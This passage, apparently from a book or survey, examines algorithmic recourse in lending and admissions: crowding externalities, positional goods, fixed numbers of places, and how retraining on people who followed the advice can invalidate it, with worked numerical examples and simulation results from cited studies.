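The fourth premise also omits the possibility that a change becomes harder to make when many people make it. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a university that looks at how many books applicants have at home, since this is related to how well students do. Parents could cheaply fill an attic with unread books, but if all of them did, the price of books would rise. The paper also considers applicants who falsely claim to be near the top of their school class. A few false claims may go unnoticed, but many could lead the university to audit everyone.

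In their model, an applicant's overall gain is

(benefit from her score) − (cost of her changes) − (sum of the harms that other applicants' changes do to her).

Her score depends only on her own features, so the last term can leave her worse off even if the lender has unlimited money and never changes its rule. The same could happen with the driving test if a rush of learners made lessons more expensive.

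These harms arise from different kinds of crowding:

| What goes wrong | What the followers have in common |
|---|---|
| They tie at the cut-off or push it up | Their score |
| The change becomes more expensive or leads to audits | The feature they are changing |
| They share resources that belong to one region of feature values | Their position in that region |
| Retraining on their records moves the boundary | Similar features, especially where there are few earlier records |

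Ehyaei and colleagues focus mainly on the resources of a region. They assume that each combination of features has its own resources, and that people are in balance when their numbers are proportional to those resources. This seems a reasonable description of a labour market, which has separate vacancies for nurses and programmers. It fits a bank with a single pool of money less well. The applicants at (10.8, 4.4) and (2.8, 10.4) compete for the same loans although they have little in common, and spreading people along the boundary would not make more loans available.

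### Externality, commons or positional good

All these harms are externalities, since the people who cause them do not bear them in full. Altmeyer and colleagues separate the private cost of recourse, which falls on the person who follows the advice, from its external cost, which falls on everyone else. In their hypothetical example, a university advises rejected applicants and then finds that the students it admits are more likely to fail. It stops giving advice, so future applicants who had no part in the problem lose advice they would have valued.

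Ehyaei and colleagues describe overcrowding as a tragedy of the commons. The idea goes back to an 1833 essay by the economist William Forster Lloyd on unregulated grazing on common land. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* defines it as a situation in which users with open access to a resource deplete it by acting separately in their own interest. A bank's loans do not fit this definition, because the bank decides who receives them, and a bank with 100 loans to give still has 100 however many people apply.

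The description fits better when a signal is open to everyone and overuse destroys its value. If enough applicants to the software company faked their activity on GitHub, the company could no longer use that activity to judge skill, and a programmer who had earned her record honestly would lose the benefit of it.

When the number of places is fixed, whatever helps a person win one is best described as a positional good, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. A degree that helps a candidate stand out is worth less to her once most other candidates have one. A credit score is also positional if the bank lends only to the top 100 applicants. If every applicant gained 20 points, the same 100 people would get the loans, despite the effort everyone had made to raise their score. Yang and Zhu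 write that improvement in such settings becomes "relative rather than absolute". They compare the result to involution, a term from sociology for competition in which people put in more and more effort as the common standard rises.

The score is positional, but the change that raises it can be worth making anyway. The woman who saved £3,000 still has her savings if the bank refuses her again, and may find them useful. An applicant who put the same effort into faking activity would gain nothing from it if refused.

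### An adviser with two prisoners

*Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse* (O'Brien and Kim, 2021) uses game theory to show how advice that is good for one person can harm another. In its example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners can each betray the other to the police or stay silent. Their choices together determine how many years each has taken off his sentence. In this table, the first number in each pair is prisoner A's reduction.

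| | B betrays | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A betrays | 3.5, 3.5 | 10, 1 |
| A stays silent | 1, 10 | 5, 5 |

Suppose A has stayed silent, B has betrayed him, and A asks for advice. The advice from ordinary recourse is to betray B, which raises A's sentence reduction from 1 year to 3.5. B's reduction falls from 10 years to 3.5, and the total falls from 11 to 7. If both prisoners had stayed silent, A would get the same advice, and following it would raise his reduction from 5 years to 10. B's reduction would fall from 5 years to 1, but the total would rise from 10 to 11.

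O'Brien and Kim conclude that an adviser can pursue three aims that may conflict. Single-agent-efficient recourse, the usual kind, is based only on the advised person's outcome. Social-welfare-efficient recourse is the easiest action that increases the sum of everyone's predicted outcomes. Pareto-efficient recourse is the easiest action that lowers nobody's predicted outcome. An adviser can also combine these conditions, for instance by looking for an action that helps the advised person and harms no one. Economists would normally call such a change a Pareto improvement, and call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing.

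To test the criteria, O'Brien and Kim took 3,294 single-round games from an experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma for money. Ordinary recourse produced 434 recommendations, each of which helped the advised player, harmed the opponent and reduced the players' combined payoff. When the researchers also required that no one be harmed, no recommendations remained. When they required only a higher combined payoff, there were 2,860, all of which made the advised player worse off.

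We can learn little about how people behave from these results, because under the experiment's payoffs a silent player always gains by betraying, and a player who has betrayed always raises the total by staying silent instead. The two numbers add up to 3,294, so they presumably count the advised players who had been silent and those who had betrayed. The exercise does show that an adviser who cares about the group may have to recommend something that harms the person asking. O'Brien and Kim leave open whether doing so is ever acceptable.

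Their example assumes that the adviser can predict both prisoners' outcomes perfectly and knows what each has chosen so far. For the general method, the adviser also needs a causal model of how each person's action affects everyone else's result, with no hidden common causes. O'Brien and Kim say such a model is difficult to learn from data, which they call a serious limitation. A bank would have to know how thousands of applicants affect one another, including some who have not applied yet.

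The prisoner's dilemma also differs from overcrowding because betrayal gives a prisoner a better result than silence whatever the other one does. If the adviser tells two silent prisoners to betray each other, both end up with 3.5 years instead of the 10 they expected, but each would have done even worse by being the only one to ignore the advice. A borrower, by contrast, may spend a year saving and, if enough others reach the cut-off, be no more likely to get the loan than if she had done nothing. The dilemma explains how people who follow advice can harm others, but only partly explains how the advice can fail them.

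The two new criteria are hard to apply when the number of places is fixed. If a bank has already allocated its 100 loans, a rejected applicant can gain one only if somebody else loses one, so Pareto-efficient recourse would rule out advising her. Social-welfare-efficient recourse would also rule out the advice if the bank counts each acceptance equally, because the total stays at 100. O'Brien and Kim mention a milder version that forbids only a fall in the total. It would allow the advice, but it would also let the bank send the same advice to thousands of people, because the total doesn't include the effort of those who fail.

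### The comparison with navigation software

O'Brien and Kim suggest that their approach could apply to navigation apps, because they recommend routes to many drivers at once. Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes when clear and 40 when everyone uses it, while a back road always takes 30. An app that advises each driver as if the main road were clear will send them all that way, and each will arrive ten minutes later than by the back road. O'Brien and Kim cite research from 2018 as evidence that this kind of routing adds to real congestion. In 2021 they knew of no major navigation company that had publicly addressed the problem.

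The comparison shows how advice that is sensible for each person can fail when many people follow it. However, drivers delay one another only if they use the same stretch of road, which corresponds to crowding in features. Borrowers competing for a fixed number of loans can reduce each other's chances even if they are at opposite ends of the decision boundary.

Feedback is also much slower in lending. An app with live traffic data can detect a jam within minutes and redirect the drivers behind it, whereas a bank may not discover the crowd until people reapply after months of saving. Drivers caught in a jam still reach their destination late, but if 1,000 people reach the cut-off for 100 loans, at least 900 of them will not get the loan they were working towards.

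## When the number of places is fixed

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank that has money for 100 loans. Their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bank lends to the 100 highest scorers, which puts the cut-off at 0.9, and tells everyone else how to reach 0.9. The scoring model stays the same, so any failure of the advice comes from the shortage of loans.

### Aiming for the old cut-off or above it

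Assume first that the bank reallocates all 100 loans among the same 1,000 people a year later, as it might with credit lines that come up for renewal. The 100 people who scored between 0.8 and 0.9 follow the advice and rise to exactly 0.9. The existing borrowers all score higher than that, so they keep all 100 loans and nobody who followed the advice gets one.

The bank could have told them to aim for 0.95 instead. Fifty existing borrowers score above 0.95 and keep their loans. The 100 followers tie for the other 50 loans, so half of them get one. The 50 borrowers with scores between 0.9 and 0.95 lose their loans, although their finances are as good as they were a year earlier.

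More generally, if m people rise to a target q of at least 0.9, 1,000 × (1 − q) existing borrowers remain ahead of them, which leaves 1,000 × (q − 0.9) loans for the followers. The share of followers who succeed is this number divided by m, up to a maximum of 1. With a target of 1, all 100 followers would get loans and displace every existing borrower.

### A ceiling on success

Let α be the share of applicants that the bank can accept. Out of N applicants, it accepts αN and rejects (1 − α)N. Even if every loan went to someone it had previously rejected, only αN of those (1 − α)N people could get one. The share of rejected applicants who can succeed is therefore at most

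α / (1 − α),

or 1 if this figure is above 1.

With 100 loans for 1,000 people, α is 0.1 and the ceiling is 11%. It rises to 25% if the bank can accept a fifth of applicants and to 67% if it can accept 40%. If the bank can accept half, the ceiling reaches 100% and no longer limits the success rate. The ceiling applies to rejected applicants as a whole, so a small group who follow the advice can do much better, like the 100 people who aim for a score of 1. But if all 900 rejected people act on the bank's letter, at least 800 of them will fail. Even 11% is optimistic, because it requires the bank to replace everyone it accepted the first time.

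Jabbari states this ceiling and also tests how much ordinary advice achieves, by simulating how people respond to it. The simulations use four real datasets, including credit and income records, and two artificial populations. In the main setting, 40% of people could be accepted, so the ceiling was 67%. Every rejected person who could reach the old cut-off within a fixed limit on effort did so. This took effort but barely raised the share who got in, which was close to zero without any advice. The likely reason, as in the 1,000-person example, is that the people accepted at first stayed in the competition, and most of them scored above the old cut-off. Policies designed to account for the rise in the cut-off got more people in but required more effort.

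### When successful applicants leave

A person who gets a mortgage or a university place usually stops applying. Suppose the 100 successful applicants leave and 100 newcomers arrive, with scores that are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bank has another 100 loans. Ten newcomers score above 0.9 and get loans, which leaves 90 for people at 0.9. If 100 rejected people have raised their scores to 0.9, 90% of them get one, but if 200 have done so, only 45% do.

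These success rates make the advice look more useful than it is, because competition became easier when the strongest applicants left. If nobody had changed anything, the bank would have had to lower its cut-off score to about 0.82 to fill its 100 places, and about 82 of the people it had rejected would have got a loan with the scores they already had. The table assumes that the people who follow the advice are those closest to the cut-off.

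| Rejected people who rise to 0.9 | Followers who get a loan | Success rate | Followers who would have got a loan if nobody had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 82 |
| 200 | 90 | 45% | 82 |
| 900 | 90 | 10% | 82 |

When 50 people follow the advice, it never fails, but none of them needed it. When 100 people spend a year following it, they gain eight extra loans in total, which would otherwise have gone to newcomers who scored between 0.82 and 0.9.

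Each of the 100 still had good reason to follow the advice. If a woman who started at 0.85 had been the only one to ignore it, she would have had no chance, because the 99 others at 0.9 and the ten newcomers above them would have filled every place. By following it, she had a 90% chance. But if all 100 had ignored it, she would have got a loan with her original 0.85.

The followers exactly fill the remaining loans only if 90 people rise to 0.9. More generally, Fonseca and colleagues state that the number of people who meet the last cut-off must equal the number of places for this balance to hold. If fewer people meet it, the cut-off falls and the followers have worked harder than necessary. If more people meet it, some must be turned away, and in this example the cut-off stays at 0.9 because the followers are tied there.

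People who are turned away may apply again, which lowers the success rate over time. After 200 people compete for 90 loans, 110 are still waiting at 0.9. If the bank keeps the same advice and cut-off, and another 200 people reach 0.9 before the next round, 310 will compete for the next 90 loans and the success rate will drop to 29%. If 200 more join them for the round after that, it will drop to 21%.

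### Simulations over many rounds

Later studies of recourse under competition build on a simulation that Fonseca and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with 100 applicants, each with two features drawn independently from a bell curve. In every round, a logistic regression scores everyone, and the 10 highest scorers succeed and leave. The others receive advice on how to reach the lowest successful score, computed with the method of Ustun and colleagues. Newcomers then join, and their number, between 8 and 12, stays the same in every round of a run. Each run lasts 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds.

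They measured how often the advice kept its promise with a quantity they call recourse reliability:

RRₜ = |Cₜ ∩ Pₜ| / |Cₜ|.

Cₜ is the set of previously rejected people whose score in round t meets or exceeds the cut-off from the round before. Pₜ is the set of people accepted in round t. Reliability is therefore the share of those who reached the score they were told to reach who were then accepted. In the example with newcomers, it is 0.9 for 100 followers and 0.45 for 200. The measure leaves out people who tried to reach the score but fell short. It also doesn't account for what would have happened without the advice, so reliability would be a perfect 1 for the 50 followers who had no need to change.

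The simulation has a setting, g, between 0 and 1, which the paper describes inconsistently. It introduces g as the ease of acting on the advice, but its summary of the results treats a higher g as greater difficulty. The formula supports the first reading, because g is the probability that a person follows the advice when applicants either follow it exactly or do nothing. *The Game Of Recourse* (Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2024) also describes g as ease. On this reading, reliability fell close to zero when at least about half of the rejected applicants followed the advice in each round and at least about nine newcomers arrived for every ten places.

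A growing queue would explain most of this. If half of the 90 people rejected in the first round rise to the cut-off, 45 of them compete for the nine or so places that strong newcomers leave open, and about 20% succeed. The others wait at the cut-off while more people join them. Once nearly all 90 are waiting, about 10% succeed each round. When 12 newcomers arrive for 10 places, the pool also grows by two people a round, which lowers the rate further.

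Reliability was higher overall when applicants could overshoot the target or fall short, but it also varied widely between rounds. The researchers think this is because people take longer to reach the cut-off and rarely tie. When only 8 or 9 newcomers arrived for 10 places, the pool shrank and the cut-off fell, so some followers had made more effort than they needed to. In another version, people near the cut-off were more likely to act than people far below it. This generally reduced reliability, probably because more people crossed the cut-off in each round. Reliability in this version was also lower with fewer newcomers, the reverse of the overall pattern. The simulation therefore gives no simple rule for how the number of newcomers affects the advice's reliability, though the cut-off rarely stayed still in any version.

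The researchers also trained the scoring model on randomly generated labels, so a higher score in the simulation does not reflect any real ability. The results concern only how many people compete for a given number of places, and cannot show whether those who followed the advice became better borrowers.

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the same kind of advice in a more detailed simulation. Applicants can get discouraged and leave for good, which is more likely after several failures or when the advice requires a large change. Some features are harder to change than others, and an attempt to change one can fail. People who have made only part of the change are less confident and tend to wait before they reapply.

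The researchers varied how hard it was to make changes and whether people could wait for one round or up to five. In all four combinations, advice to reach the last cut-off had a reliability of about 0.4, well above the near-zero figures for applicants who follow the advice exactly. Dropouts and failed attempts probably account for some of the difference, because they reduce the number of people who reach the cut-off together and so improve the chances of those who do.

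### How the accepted group sets the standard and the direction

In these simulations the cut-off moves while the scoring model stays fixed. Yang and Zhu let the model's weights change too. In each round, a decision-maker such as a university selects a fixed share of candidates and chooses the weights that maximise the selected group's average score. The decision-maker could inflate this average by scaling up every weight, so Yang and Zhu penalise large weights. The resulting weights, described earlier, are the selected group's average features divided by a constant that sets the strength of the penalty.

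The selected group therefore sets both the cut-off and the changes that others need to make to reach it. Suppose candidates have a grade average they can no longer change and an exam mark they can, both measured from 0 to 1, and the constant is 1. If the selected group averages 0.8 for grades and 0.6 for the exam, those averages are the weights. A candidate 0.2 short of the cut-off must raise her exam mark by 0.33. If the selected group had averaged only 0.3 in the exam, she would have to raise her mark by 0.67 to make up the same shortfall, at four times the cost, because the cost grows with the square of the change.

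Rejected candidates then improve, the university selects again and the weights change. Candidates in this part of the model do not stop at the cut-off. They value every extra point and keep going until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. For a candidate who improves a mark by γ and has room to improve it by Δ before reaching the maximum, the cost is

(k/2) · γ² − θ · log(Δ − γ),

where k and θ are positive constants. The second term makes the last few marks extremely expensive. If each unit of improvement is worth S to the candidate, she makes no further effort once Δ is θ/S or less.

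Yang and Zhu define an equilibrium as a state in which no rejected candidate moves any more. Candidates may stop because improving further takes too much effort, or because the weights on all the changeable features have fallen to zero, so effort would achieve nothing. If some candidates remain rejected in the second case, Yang and Zhu call the result social stratification, because people's places depend entirely on things they cannot change. However, the weights, apart from the constant, equal the average features of the selected group, so a changeable feature can have zero weight only if the group averages exactly zero on it. That is impossible with ordinary exam marks, so exam candidates are more likely to stop because improving further takes too much effort.

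This is roughly what happens in the paper's numerical example, where candidates cannot change their college grades but can raise their score in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, up to its maximum of 340. For the first 20 rounds, the rejected candidates raise their GRE scores steadily. Between rounds 20 and 40 they slow down as they approach the maximum, and their scores become more alike. Once nearly everyone has a high GRE score, candidates differ mostly in their grades. Selection then depends more on their grades, which they cannot change, even though they have put a great deal of work into raising their scores.

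The paper argues that competition can also widen the gap between the selected and the rejected, measured as the distance between the two groups' average features. It concludes that the gap grows whenever the selected group's average moves further in a round than the rejected group's. That is true if both averages move in the same direction, with the selected group in front. If they move towards each other, the gap shrinks whichever moves further. The model therefore shows that gaps can persist and sometimes widen, but not that competition always widens them.

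The model also simplifies in other ways. The score is linear, nobody behaves unpredictably, and in the dynamic version each person can change only one feature. Successful candidates stay in the pool and no newcomers arrive, so the model fits a yearly ranking of the same staff better than it fits university admissions. It also leaves out how well candidates would do if selected, and the university rewards resemblance to the people at the top whether or not that resemblance predicts anything.

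Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, extended the 2023 simulation to two groups and found a lasting gap in effort. The strongest members of both groups had similar scores, but the weaker members of the disadvantaged group started further behind. The researchers added up the effort each successful person had made since first being rejected. Over 20 rounds, members of the disadvantaged group consistently made more effort for each success. Much of this gap follows from the starting positions, but it still means a university could admit equal shares of both groups and require much more effort from one.

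### Effort that leaves the ranking unchanged

People who follow recourse advice act as if nobody else will move. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) instead analyses applicants who expect everyone to compete. Each applicant has a skill level and chooses how much effort to make, and their score is skill multiplied by effort. A school then admits applicants by rank. The model assumes that effort benefits applicants only by improving their chance of admission.

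In this model, applicants have the same chances of admission as they would if nobody made any effort, a result Liu and colleagues call rank preservation. A more skilled applicant can reach any given score with less effort, so if reaching that score is worthwhile for one applicant, it is at least as worthwhile for anyone more skilled.

They illustrate the model with simple functions that let us calculate people's effort. Applicants are ranked by skill from 0 to 1, and their score is twice their rank times the square root of their effort. The cost of effort is its square, and the value of a place is 1. If the school admits the top fifth, the strongest applicants to miss out have a rank just below 0.8. They would be willing to make an effort of up to 1, where the cost equals the value of a place. That effort would give them a score of 1.6, so everyone above them must reach 1.6 to keep them out.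 The weakest admitted applicant makes an effort of 1 and gains nothing overall. The most skilled applicant needs an effort of only 0.64, which costs 0.41. On average, the effort of those admitted costs 65% of the value of a place.

The school can reduce this pressure by adding chance. The table compares three ways to fill the same number of places.

| How the school admits a fifth of applicants | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants | Share of the places' value spent on effort |
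|---|---|---|---|
| The top fifth all get in | 1.60 | 0.32 | 65% |
| Everyone in the top half has a 40% chance | 0.80 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Everyone has a 20% chance | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Applicants are best off with a pure lottery, because nobody needs to make an effort. Of the three options, taking the top fifth gives the school the highest scores. The average score of all applicants is highest under the option in between, because more people then have a reason to try. The scores of zero in the lottery result from the model's assumption that a person who makes no effort scores nothing, however skilled.

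Some people also have to work harder than others to compete. In a version with two equally skilled groups, one group has better schools or other advantages that make each unit of effort count for more. With the same functions as before, a person whose effort counts for 20% less must make 56% more effort to reach a given score, at 2.4 times the cost. Some members of the disadvantaged group get in by making this extra effort, but others lose places to equally skilled members of the advantaged group.

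Rank preservation requires that applicants foresee the competition and all find the same effort equally burdensome. Recourse advice can change the ranking because some people receive it and act on it while others do nothing. For example, the followers who aimed for 0.95 displaced 50 existing borrowers. If those borrowers had expected the challenge, many would probably have raised their own scores. The existing borrowers might then have kept their loans, but both groups would have worked harder for a year.

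### When effort makes people better qualified

The obvious objection is that effort is not wasted if it makes people better qualified or leaves them with something useful, like the woman's £3,000 in savings. Let b be what a person gains from the change itself, c its cost, V the value of a place to her, and Δp the increase in her chance of getting one. The change is worth making if

b + Δp · V > c.

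For one person, Δp can be large enough to justify making the change. Across all applicants, gains and losses of places cancel out if a place is worth the same to each of them. The group then benefits only if the changes are worth more in themselves than the effort and money spent on them. This is plausible when someone acquires a useful skill, but much less so when someone spends months practising the format of a test.

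Other people may benefit as well. A bank with better-qualified applicants should have fewer defaults, and it might then make more loans, in which case the number of places was not really fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that society gains when all applicants score higher, including those who are turned away, because higher test scores are associated with higher productivity and economic growth. *College assignment as a large contest* (Bodoh-Creed and Hickman, 2018) models students who compete for college places by acquiring knowledge and skills that make them more productive, and that they keep even if they lose.

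The closest evidence on whether competitive effort has such lasting benefits comes from university entrance exams. In *Lasting Effects of Retaking College Admission Exams*, Frisancho, Gallegos and González (2026) studied students in Chile who first took the national exam in 2010. Each degree programme there has a limited number of places, and its cut-off is the score of the last student admitted. The researchers compared students who narrowly missed the cut-off for their favourite programme with students who narrowly cleared it, and followed both groups for 15 years.

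Those who narrowly missed were 4.3 percentage points more likely to take the exam again, an increase of 44%. Retaking raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also improved their chances of getting in and enrolling, mainly because of the better scores rather than because they applied to different programmes. But they graduated at the same rate as comparable students who had not retaken the exam, and from programmes with similar employment and pay. The researchers conclude that retaking reshuffles students among places without a net gain in welfare. Those who retook the exam had also given up a year, and many had paid for tutoring.

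These students did not receive algorithmic advice, and the study can't rule out that they learned something useful. It uses the average pay for each programme, so it would not detect a student who earned more than her classmates because of what she had learned. The retakers coped with university as well as other students did, so they had not simply tricked their way into programmes that were too hard for them. Still, the results suggest that a real improvement in an exam score can get a person a place without improving her later prospects.

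The study also provides little information about the students whom the retakers displaced. Krishna, Lychagin and Frisancho (2018), in *Retaking in High Stakes Exams*, estimated a model of this effect with data from Turkey's university entrance exam. Retakers increase competition and raise the cut-offs for everyone else. According to the model, limiting retakes would make all students better off in expectation, before they know how well they will do, and most of them better off once the results are in. The minority who would lose out may well include some students who would have passed on their next attempt.

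## When the classifier is retrained on those who followed the advice

A bank's advice can fail even when the bank has enough money to lend to every creditworthy applicant. Suppose it tells several thousand rejected applicants to save £3,000 more, and most of them do. A year later, it retrains its classifier on records that include these people. If they repay less often than earlier borrowers with the same savings, the new classifier will give savings less weight, and the bank may refuse people who did what it advised.

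Researchers first studied retraining after outside changes, such as the passage of time. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) found that such updates could invalidate the advice of leading methods. They also proved a trade-off between the effort a change takes and the risk that an update will invalidate it. In the bank's case, the advice itself causes the change, which König and colleagues call performativity. When many people act on advice, they change the data and therefore the next classifier trained on it.

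### What performative validity requires

Once followers start to reapply, the bank fits its new classifier to a mixture of old and new records:

α · (all original applicants) + (1 − α) · (rejected applicants after following the advice),

where α is a share between 0 and 1. The new classifier accepts a combination of features if enough people with that combination are qualified, say at least 50%. Advice is performatively valid if the new classifier accepts every combination that the old one accepted, whatever the value of α.

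The definition assumes a perfectly fitted classifier, so any failure is caused by people following the advice, not by chance errors in training. It also keeps the threshold fixed at 50%, which separates this problem from the one where a shortage of places raises the cut-off.

Whether advice stays valid depends on how followers compare with people whose applications now look the same. Suppose two applicants each have £8,000 in savings, but one has had the money for years and the other saved the last £3,000 because of the bank's letter. König and colleagues prove that the estimates for accepted combinations stay the same if and only if knowing who followed the advice would not help predict who is qualified. If followers are less likely to repay than others with the same application details, the estimate for both applicants falls. If it falls below the threshold, the bank will refuse both, including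 the one who never received a letter.

### A degree that stops counting

König and colleagues construct an example in which even sensible-looking advice fails. The software company from their earlier example now screens applicants by whether they have a master's degree and whether they are active on GitHub. It cannot observe their autonomy, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and those with one are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are.

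| Degree | Active on GitHub | Share of applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 27.5% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 22.5% | 100% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 55% |

With a threshold of 50%, the company rejects only the people in the first row and advises them to get a degree. These people were inactive on GitHub because their autonomy was 0.55 or less, and a degree makes them qualified only if their autonomy is above 0.45. The degree therefore qualifies 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, of the group. Once they have their degrees, they are all active on GitHub too, so the company cannot tell them apart from the original graduates, of whom 55% are qualified.

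Suppose followers make up 20% of the data for the new classifier. Half of the remaining 80% have degrees, so original graduates account for 40% of the records. The qualified share of everyone with a degree is then

(0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43.

This is below 50%, so the new classifier rejects everyone with a degree. (The paper weights the two groups differently and gives about 48%, which leads to the same decision.) By the formula above, the share falls to 50% when followers make up only about 7% of the data. Followers who became qualified lose the interview they worked for, and graduates who never needed advice lose theirs too.

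Improvement-focused recourse would avoid this mistake if the company could tailor it to the person, because it would then estimate a rejected applicant's chance of being qualified after the degree at 18%. The less precise version, which relies on average effects, would estimate that chance at 55% and recommend the degree unless the company required a higher probability.

### Causes, effects and two sources of failure

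In this example the degree is a cause of being qualified, and GitHub activity is an effect of it. The advice changed only the cause. It failed because the company had used the effect to decide whom to reject and advise, and had thereby picked out people with low autonomy. König and colleagues prove that performative invalidity has only two possible sources:

1. The decision or the advice depends on effect variables, as it did here.
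2. The advice tells people to change an effect variable, for instance to post more updates on GitHub.

For the proof, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, showing each variable before and after the person acts. They then check whether any chain of arrows connects the action to her qualification in a way her new features do not account for. Chains through her new causes, such as a degree, are accounted for because the company can see those causes. Two other kinds of chain may not be. One runs from the action back to the old effect variables that prompted it, and from there to hidden influences, such as autonomy, that still affect her. The other runs from the action to a new effect variable, which the company reads as a sign of skill although the action produced it. If the action is linked to neither the old effect variables nor the new ones, followers are as likely to be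 qualified as their lookalikes. If either link exists, the advice can fail, but it does not always do so. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences several variables at once.

A second example isolates the harm from changing an effect. A patient in a closed psychiatric facility asks to spend a day outside. The staff have a general score for the patient and a score from a quick examination of her mood that day. Both scores are centred on zero, and higher means safer. The staff agree if the two add up to at least zero, where the outing has a 50% chance of being safe. A patient with a general score of −1 therefore needs a mood score of +1. If she gets it by giving more cheerful answers, her real chance of being safe depends only on her general score and is 16%.

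Honest patients with the same two scores as these followers are exactly at the 50% threshold, so even a few followers pull the estimate below it. As more patients adjust their answers, the mood score becomes less predictive, and the boundary moves towards a general score of zero. Followers with a general score below zero are turned down again, while those above zero are still accepted.

Eliminating the first source entirely would require a classifier that ignores effect variables. Such a classifier may be much less accurate, and whoever writes the advice may not control the classifier. König and colleagues therefore identify two conditions under which a classifier can safely use effect variables, provided that the advice changes only causes.

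Advice of this kind stays valid if the hidden influences vary at random between applications, as the weather does in the hospital example. If autonomy changed in this way, 55% of the followers with new degrees would be qualified, like other graduates. The advice also stays valid if a person's features reveal as much about the hidden influences after the change as before, which is the case when the influences add up or multiply. The degree example doesn't meet this condition because a degree makes everyone active on GitHub, which hides the low autonomy that inactivity had revealed. If the degree had raised everyone's activity by the same amount, followers would have remained less active than other graduates, and the classifier could have taken this into account from the start.

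### Experiments with the three kinds of advice

König and colleagues tested the theory on five invented populations and a sixth modelled on real student records, where the task is to predict first-year college grades. Each population has one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change. People therefore got advice to change the effect from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and advice to change the cause from improvement-focused recourse. Everyone who received advice followed it exactly, and they supplied one third of the data for the new classifier.

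The table gives the change in the share of followers accepted after retraining, in percentage points. Ranges cover the two versions of causal recourse.

| Population | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, influences add up | −94 | −90 to −93 | 0 |
| Linear, influences multiply | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Non-linear, influences add up | −88 | −87 | 0 |
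| Non-linear, influences multiply | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

In the college setting, the old classifier would have accepted about 80 of every 100 followers of the two standard methods whom the new one rejected. The fourth population is an exception. Followers of counterfactual explanations there were on average 16 points less likely to be qualified than their lookalikes, but the new classifier still accepted nearly all of them, presumably because their estimates had been well above the threshold.

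Improvement-focused recourse also worked in the populations that meet neither condition, where the theory doesn't guarantee that it will. In the cubic population, people who followed the individually tailored version were on average 21 percentage points more likely to be qualified than their lookalikes.

The researchers made effects easier to change than causes to bring out the difference, so these results do not show how often this is true of real loans or jobs. The methods also used the true equations of each population, which a lender would not know. Even the version that needs only a causal diagram took its probabilities from those equations. For the college data, the researchers assumed a diagram from earlier work and fitted a linear model to it, so the followers' grades are simulated too.

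### Retraining again and again

A lender that retrains regularly will give new advice with each new classifier, and people will respond to that advice too. Avasarala and colleagues study whether this process ever settles. They look for a stable classifier, one that the lender would get again after using it, letting people respond and retraining. Advice based on a stable classifier is also performatively valid.

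Much depends on how strongly people respond. Here is a simplified case of their model. A single feature, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, exactly equals the quality that the lender wants to predict. The score is the feature multiplied by a weight w, with no constant added. People can inflate the feature without improving, and the more it counts, the more they do so. If everyone inflates it by 5w, the weight that best fits the new data by least squares is

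1 / (1 + 25w²).

The lender starts with a weight of 1 on the feature, everyone inflates it by 5, and retraining lowers the weight to 0.04. Inflating the feature is now hardly worthwhile, so people barely do it, and the next retraining raises the weight to 0.96. The weight then alternates between about 0.04 and 0.96, and advice based on either classifier is out of date by the next round. If inflating is harder and people do it only by w, the current weight, the weight settles at 0.68.

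Avasarala and colleagues found both patterns in simulations. On a partly artificial loan dataset, full retraining settled quickly when responses were weak but never settled when they were strong. On records of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every response strength they tried. Adjusting the classifier in small steps brought steady progress on both datasets. However, their mathematical guarantee covers only responses more than a billion times weaker than the strongest ones in the experiments.

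The stable classifiers also predicted outcomes better than a classifier trained as if nobody would respond, and their advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But to compute a stable classifier in advance, the lender must know how each feature affects the others and the outcome.

### Fifty rounds of simulated advice

Altmeyer and colleagues published an early simulation of this feedback in 2023, before König and colleagues defined performative validity. They started with a population of accepted and rejected people and ran 50 rounds. In each round, a random 5% of those still in the rejected group received advice and followed it exactly. The researchers then trained the classifier further on the changed data. Nobody joined or left the population, and most of the people rejected at the start had followed advice by the end.

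The researchers compared several ways of computing the advice:

- the original method of Wachter and colleagues, which stops near the boundary
- DiCE, which generates varied suggestions
- REVISE and CLUE, which search in a latent space for realistic features
- a greedy method that seeks features the classifier accepts with high confidence

The experiments used four artificial datasets of 1,000 people each and 5,000 records sampled from each of three real datasets, two about credit and one about house prices in California. The classifiers were a linear model, a neural network and a group of five networks.

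Every method changed the data and the classifier. On artificial data in which the two groups overlapped, the final classifier gave a different result from the original for up to nearly 25% of people. The researchers also measured the F-score, which balances wrongly accepted people against wrongly rejected ones, on a sample that had received no advice. It fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points even for the latent-space methods, which did best. When a straight line could easily separate the two groups, the classifier still changed, but the F-score barely fell.

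On the real datasets, the largest average fall was more than 10 points, for credit-card defaults, where the classifier was initially weakest. Latent-space methods no longer limited the change in the classifier. They also changed the accepted group far more than other methods did, probably because the model meant to produce realistic people had not learned these more complicated data well. Linear classifiers generally changed the most.

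### Advice that disturbs the classifier less

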